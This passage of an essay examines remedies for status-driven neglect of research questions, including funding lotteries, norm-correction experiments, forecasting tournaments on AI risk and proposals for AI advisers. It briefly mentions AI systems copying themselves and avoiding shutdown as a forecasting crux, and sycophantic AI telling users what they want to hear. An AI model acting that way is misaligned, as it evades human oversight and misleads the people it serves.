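The threshold is the main weakness of any partial lottery, because an assessor who thinks a subject is worthless can reject the application before the draw. Fry says the reviewers of his first application objected to spending public money on fruitless pursuits. A lottery could have helped him only if the assessors had been limited to judging whether the experiment would work. Applicants may also submit more proposals to improve their odds, which would increase the assessors' work unless the funder limited the number.

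A lottery also discards whatever the panel knows about the applications that pass. If the best 20 of the 60 would each produce twice as much as the others, drawing lots would lose a third of what the funder could have achieved. If experts can't tell which of the 60 are best, drawing lots would lose almost nothing. The low agreement between reviewers at the 2017 conference suggests that rankings of acceptable work are very noisy, but panels may still be able to pick out the very best applications.

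A lottery could also help funders measure how much difference their money makes, which is hard to do when a panel chooses the winners. Because chance decides who gets funded, funders can compare what the winners and losers go on to achieve. If enough applications on an unfashionable question entered the draw, this comparison could help test the usual claim that nothing would come of studying it.

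### Telling people what their peers think

Blind review and lotteries change how institutions treat researchers. The third remedy is meant to correct pluralistic ignorance. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested it in *Misperceived Social Norms*, using a question about family life in Saudi Arabia.

Researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of 30 from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three quarters underestimated how many in their group had agreed, even though they earned money for accurate guesses.

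Bursztyn and colleagues then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man could either take a gift card or sign his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned to ask what had happened since.

| | Men not told the true figure | Men told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the job-matching service | 23% | 32% |
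| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |

The experiment was too small to show whether more wives ended up with jobs, and the later figures rely on husbands' reports. But the pattern fits the explanation well. The increase in sign-ups came only from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. Months later, the men who heard the true figure still gave higher estimates of that support.

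The men might have exaggerated their support to please the researchers. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national survey of about 1,500 men and used a list experiment for half of them. The list experiment gave 80% support, compared with 82% from the direct question.

They also worked with a survey company that offered about 300 women a one-day job, either telephoning people from home or, for 20% more pay, interviewing them in shopping centres. Of the women who heard that most young married men approved of women working outside the home, 33% chose the shopping centre and 26% turned up to work there, compared with 18% and 15% of the rest.

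*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* put the same questions to students at a university in Riyadh. The students also underestimated support for women working, but the pattern was markedly different on questions about how women's work affects the family. A man may therefore know what his friends think about women's jobs in general but misjudge their views on working mothers, or the other way round. The survey didn't test whether correcting these misperceptions would change what the students did.

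Correcting beliefs has worked less well against student drinking. The discussions that Schroeder and Prentice organised at Princeton seemed to reduce drinking, but David Foxcroft and colleagues reviewed 70 trials in 2015 and found that telling students what their peers really drink or think had effects too small to be of much practical use. Most of the Saudi men already approved of women working and may only have needed reassurance, whereas a student who enjoys drinking has reasons to continue that don't depend on what others think.

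Publishing private opinions can also backfire. In an experiment reported in 2007, Wesley Schultz and colleagues told Californian households how much electricity their neighbours used. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less began to use more, unless the message also expressed approval of their low use. Similarly, if researchers believe that 40% of their colleagues think a question is important and a survey finds that only 27% do, those who care about it may become more reluctant to say so.

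Publishing the true figure can therefore help either side of a dispute. The language researchers surveyed in 2022 greatly overestimated their colleagues' confidence in bigger models, so publishing that result would encourage sceptics of scale. They guessed their colleagues' views on AGI fairly accurately, so a campaign would have had little to correct.

The figure people are given also has to be accurate. In Riyadh, each man learned how the other men in the room had answered. But only about one in ten researchers replies to the largest surveys about AI risk, so the respondents may not represent the field, and publishing their results could replace one false belief about it with another.

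### Choosing questions or judging submissions?

Trials of blind review have mostly measured how reviewers judged finished papers. In the 2017 conference trial, Tomkins and colleagues also recorded which papers reviewers asked to read, which is closer to measuring attention. Reviewers who could see who wrote each paper were slightly more likely to ask for papers from top universities and companies. But they were still choosing among finished papers, and Tomkins and colleagues didn't report whether seeing names changed which topics they chose.

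Lotteries could influence researchers earlier, when they decide what to propose. More people applied to the British Academy after the change, so the way a funder chooses may affect who applies. The Academy could compare the subjects of applications from before and after 2022 to see whether it also affects what they want to study. A better test would be to divide universities at random into two groups, tell one group that a lottery would decide the next round, and compare what staff in each group proposed.

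Of the three remedies, only correcting beliefs about peers has changed what people did before anyone judged their work. Those people were deciding whether to look for jobs, not what to research. Signing up for a job-matching service takes a few minutes, but a researcher who changes subject may lose years of accumulated credit. She would also still need funding for her next project, even if she knew that her colleagues privately approved.

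A trial with researchers could start with an anonymous survey asking everyone in a field which neglected questions matter. The investigators would send the results to a random half of the departments and see what people there applied to study over the next two years. They would need a high response rate, and they should commit in advance to publishing the survey results even if hardly anyone cared about the questions they hoped to promote.

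## What helps when no result will show who was right?

A trial like that could show whether researchers took up the questions their colleagues privately cared about, but not whether those questions mattered. An experiment could answer Bell's question within a few years, but none will reveal how much an insect's suffering matters compared with a person's. People who make the right choice now about the long-term dangers of AI may die before events show they were right.

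Waiting a few years does little to help. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, another puts it at 0.1%, and both spread the risk evenly over the next 75 years. If an observer finds them equally credible at first, then after ten years without a catastrophe she should put the probability that the first forecaster is right at about 49%, down from 50%. Meanwhile, universities have to hire people and foundations have to choose between applicants, and with so little else to judge by, they rely on reputation.

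### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree jointly design tests that should decide between their views (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried a version of this with AI risk in April and May 2023. It published the full report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", in 2024, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarise it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

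The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and the other two were experts on AI or related risks. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

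The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that fall owed little to the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the groups still disagreed.

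Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% might see a one-in-five chance of a result that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. The opposite result must raise it to 29.7%, because the average of the two, weighted by their chances, must equal her current estimate. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

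Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations of danger. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face resembles what they had in mind, so asking them again would be informative.

The sceptics took the subject seriously, and some said that even a 1% risk of catastrophe was far too high. The sceptics were as confident as the concerned group that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They put the chance of extinction or another severe outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, against the concerned group's 40%. But their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

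Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, but they couldn't rule out a wish to fit in. A follow-up could show participants their peers' reasons. Anyone who found those reasons unconvincing but still moved towards their peers' view would probably be conforming.

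An earlier tournament by the same institute had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Adversarial collaboration has therefore done more to locate disagreements than to resolve them. A participant who wanted to look open-minded could also name as her crux an event she was sure would never happen.

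*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast, concludes that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they expect different things to happen, not because they have different values. That is mildly encouraging, since events can eventually show which predictions were wrong. But if two people agree on every fact about insects and disagree about how much insects matter, there may be no further question whose answer would change either person's mind.

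### Whose earlier forecasts held up?

The earlier tournament, held in 2022, involved 169 experts and superforecasters. By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
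|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than the other group. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

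The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But one reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so each one was worth nearly seven points. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had already solved three between them.

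People who take AI risk seriously have sometimes forecast better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey whose respondents tended to expect advanced AI fairly soon and to rate its risks as high. They predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. But their forecast for a test of hacking ability was 20 points too low.

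Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts in every respect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected artificial general intelligence in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. It will count as having arrived once most panellists agree that it has, so even this result will depend on opinion.

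These records suggest that people who in 2022 expected rapid AI progress should have been taken more seriously on that subject. They are much weaker evidence of who is right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on the scored questions and how large they thought the long-term risks were. Someone can predict AI systems' exam results well and still misjudge whether a capable system would try to take power.

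A single probability can also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. Suppose one face has a star, two are blank and nobody has seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six but could be as high as four in six. A forecaster who reports both figures gives more information than one who says 40%, but may look less expert to a funder who wants a precise answer.

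### Saying whom you follow

People who can't check a question for themselves have to rely on someone else. In his LessWrong post *The problem of graceful deference*, Tsvi recommends that they say so and name the person. He thinks many people in the AI risk community expect human-level AI within a decade only because others say so, which makes the community look more united on this than it is. If they named the people they were relying on, listeners could examine those people's reasons.

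People find it harder to admit that they are deferring to others when the question is a moral one. Tsvi describes people who object to using genetic technology to influence the traits of future children, and who raise a new objection whenever someone answers the last one. He suspects some of them object because they have noticed that other people disapprove. He thinks this is often a sensible reason, but people are reluctant to give it because a moral conviction is expected to be one's own. He admits he can't distinguish these people from those who have good intuitions they can't yet put into words.

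People could game the practice by naming a prestigious thinker to show which group they belong to, or by hiding a source to seem original. Collecting everyone's written estimates before senior people speak could give an organisation much of the same benefit without relying on candour. Saying what the deference covers also helps. Wei Dai, for example, suggested in the same discussion that Yudkowsky explained the background to AI strategy well but was less good at choosing a direction.

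### Scores, prizes and reserved money

Another proposal is for funders to score questions by importance, tractability and neglect before they learn who is promoting them. A 2005 hiring experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen suggests why the order matters. Participants chose between a man and a woman for police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated, and participants tended to rate whichever strength the man had as more important. The bias disappeared when they had to commit to their criteria before learning who the candidates were. A funding panel might similarly give tractability more weight after hearing that a disreputable group supports an intractable question.

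Scores are easy to manipulate because funders multiply them. An advocate who doubles each of the three scores makes her question look eight times as valuable. Scorers can also often guess from a question's subject who supports it. A panel could reduce these problems by having members score separately and publishing the spread. If two members' estimates of tractability differ by a factor of 100, the panel at least knows what to discuss.

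Prizes for criticism pay people to say what they might otherwise keep to themselves. In 2022 GiveWell, which recommends charities, awarded $20,000 to researchers at the Happier Lives Institute who had found a problem in GiveWell's analysis of treating children for intestinal worms. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate of the treatment's cost-effectiveness by 10% to 30% as a result. It then ran a contest for further criticism of its work.

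A broader contest that year invited criticism of effective altruism. Its top prizes went to detailed reviews of GiveWell's calculations and of a model for forecasting AI, which judges could check more easily than a complaint about the movement's priorities. One pseudonymous entrant warned that the movement had a conflict of interest because it depended on the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. When his exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, the movement was still unprepared. The contest made it safer to raise an embarrassing question, but nobody had to act on it. A sponsor could even run such a contest to look open to criticism.

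A contest could also hide entrants' names. A LessWrong commenter proposed that judges compare pairs of anonymous plans for making AI safe, point by point. He worried that research counts as good when high-status researchers like it, and that people gain status by doing that kind of research. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner had described persuading colleagues that a claim was true and that it implied a second, unpopular claim, which they still rejected. Anonymity would hide the authors' status, but judges chosen for their own status might still prefer plans that resembled their own work. The organisers could check for this by giving the same entries to a second panel from another field.

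Reserving money for unfashionable questions would give researchers more to gain by working on them. In the earlier example of two questions with unequal credit, a fund that raised the neglected question's credit from 2 units to 4 would increase the number of people working on it from 17 to about 29.

Reserved money may still go unspent. From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation let its programme officers spend up to 5% of their budgets on exploratory projects without outside review, but they used far less than that. They may have seen few good proposals or been reluctant to take sole responsibility for an unusual choice. Applicants could also present fashionable work as neglected. A funder could guard against this by defining neglect in advance, for example as fewer than ten active researchers, but it would still have to reject questions that are neglected because they are worthless.

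### A code for checking claims

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* sets out a code of practice that covers how safety researchers support their claims, not which questions they choose. The code's eight principles include publishing failed results, keeping a record of uncertainties and having independent teams try to refute major claims. Its author, Keivan Navaie, looked at ten papers and found that nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent test of its main claim. Ten papers are too few for a reliable estimate, and he was the only rater.

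Researchers can satisfy a checklist without doing what it was meant to encourage, so Navaie adds seven safeguards. One is a lottery to decide which important claims outsiders will test. If it selected one claim in ten, a laboratory that made ten such claims would have a 65% chance of facing at least one test. Others include a public list of errors and random checks on whether authors released what they promised. Navaie concedes that a rich organisation could still produce convincing but hollow paperwork.

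A laboratory that adopted the code alone would bear expenses that its competitors avoided, so Navaie wants conferences, funders and regulators to impose it. Navaie also suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. These measures could make reputation matter less in judging answers, since a famous laboratory would have to pass the same tests as an unknown one. But the money would tend to go to questions that already have prestige, because neglected questions have few prominent claims to test. The code might still help neglected questions a little, because exploratory work would face much lighter requirements, mainly to label conjectures, record uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest.

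### Making safety prestigious

People could direct status towards questions they think important instead of trying to reduce its influence. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter drew on a conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, to distinguish two ways of making AI safety prestigious. People can give prestige to serious work on controlling advanced AI, or they can redefine AI safety to include work that is already more respectable, such as preventing accidents with self-driving cars. The second is often easier. For example, a university could double its number of AI safety researchers by renaming a robotics group, without anyone changing what they study.

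The commenter thought respect within the AI safety community did good, but feared that large rewards from outside would attract people who wanted money and prestige and would change the field's standards to suit themselves. Another participant replied that AI research as a whole had become highly prestigious in the 2010s, which brought in hype and dubious companies but seemed to speed up the best groups. A third argued that safety research is unusually easy for outsiders to evaluate, easier than a builder's work is for a homeowner.

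The third reply seems too optimistic, because few of the papers Navaie examined had faced an independent test. Where evaluation is hard, prestige will tend to go to work that resembles that of people who already have it. A funder could detect relabelling by comparing researchers' methods and topics before and after they were funded. If only the titles and keywords changed, the field would have gained prestige but little research.

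### Shaming the people who build AI

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued for the opposite approach, stigma. In a 2023 essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, he predicted that job losses, sexual uses of AI and violence could provoke a moral backlash. If AI research became shameful enough, he argued, investors would withdraw and researchers would move to computer games or cybersecurity. He thought researchers used to admiration would cope badly with contempt. The essay took no position on whether a backlash would be good, but Miller told readers he would probably argue later that it could reduce extinction risk faster than regulation could. He has since said that if campaigners can't reduce AI developers' salaries, they can at least reduce the prestige of the job.

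Some replies questioned whether this would work, because the profits from advanced AI could be huge and at least one government might consider the technology essential to its security. Another reader expected public anger to focus on misuse of narrow AI systems and miss the more dangerous ones. In a later exchange, someone favoured stigma for people building the most advanced systems but objected to extending it to those who make self-driving cars or are trying to stop dangerous AI, and Miller largely agreed.

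Stigma can also drive out the most careful people. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers are especially careful about safety and also more sensitive than the others to what outsiders think. If stigma leads half of them to leave, but only a tenth of the other 70, the careful group's share falls from 30% to 19%. Loury makes a similar argument about speech, in which those who most value their standing withdraw first. Miller himself says that stigmatised fields come to consist of thick-skinned people.

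He also believes that moral condemnation crushed promising research on intelligence and behaviour genetics. People who disagree with him about those fields can still accept that stigma can suppress useful work as well as dangerous work. A campaign that made it shameful to build advanced AI might also make it shameful to argue that the danger is small, which would make it harder for the public to learn whether the campaign was justified.

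### Could AI advisers do better?

Wei Dai doubts that better procedures for debate will be enough. People disagree about which arguments are good, and he thinks most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to improve their values by reflection. He thinks a solution would need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress) convincing enough for everyone to accept. Even then, people who want respect for their moral views would have a reason not to discuss how much status has shaped those views.

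Dai would prefer a pause in AI development, partly to make time for this work. If there is no pause, he hopes for AI systems that give good advice on philosophy and especially on strategy, which he has come to think people are terrible at. A donor with a billion dollars could then ask such a system, "What questions should I be asking you?" The system would have no career to protect, so it might suggest a question that no ambitious person would raise.

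A language model might also repeat the prejudices of the people who wrote its training data. In the experiments on peer review, most language models gave the same paper a better rating when it carried a famous name.

AI systems already predict events well when results arrive quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) concludes that the best models are about as accurate as superforecasters on its test, although professional forecasters still narrowly beat the bots in a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus in early 2026. Dai worries that training needs either vast amounts of data or quick, easily obtained feedback, and that philosophy and long-term strategy provide neither. He has also noted, as a reason for hope, that AI could make faster progress in these subjects than in science because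 it wouldn't have to wait for experiments. But without experiments, mistakes would also be harder to notice.

Dai fears that AI will become better at convincing people than at being right. A system that learned from users' approval might tell each person what they wanted to hear, and Dai has wondered what answers Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, gives Musk about philosophy. AI could also produce more arguments than anyone can read. If every argument drew three replies, and each reply drew three more, the tenth step alone would have 59,049 replies. People would be tempted to accept the system's conclusion, which would be another form of deference.

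Researchers could test how much more persuasive an AI adviser is when it is right by using questions with known answers that readers don't know. The AI would argue for the correct answer with half the readers and for a wrong answer with the rest. If both halves became equally convinced, its persuasiveness would be no evidence that it was right. But an AI that was more persuasive when it was right about medicine or history might still mislead people about how much insects matter, a question with no known answer.
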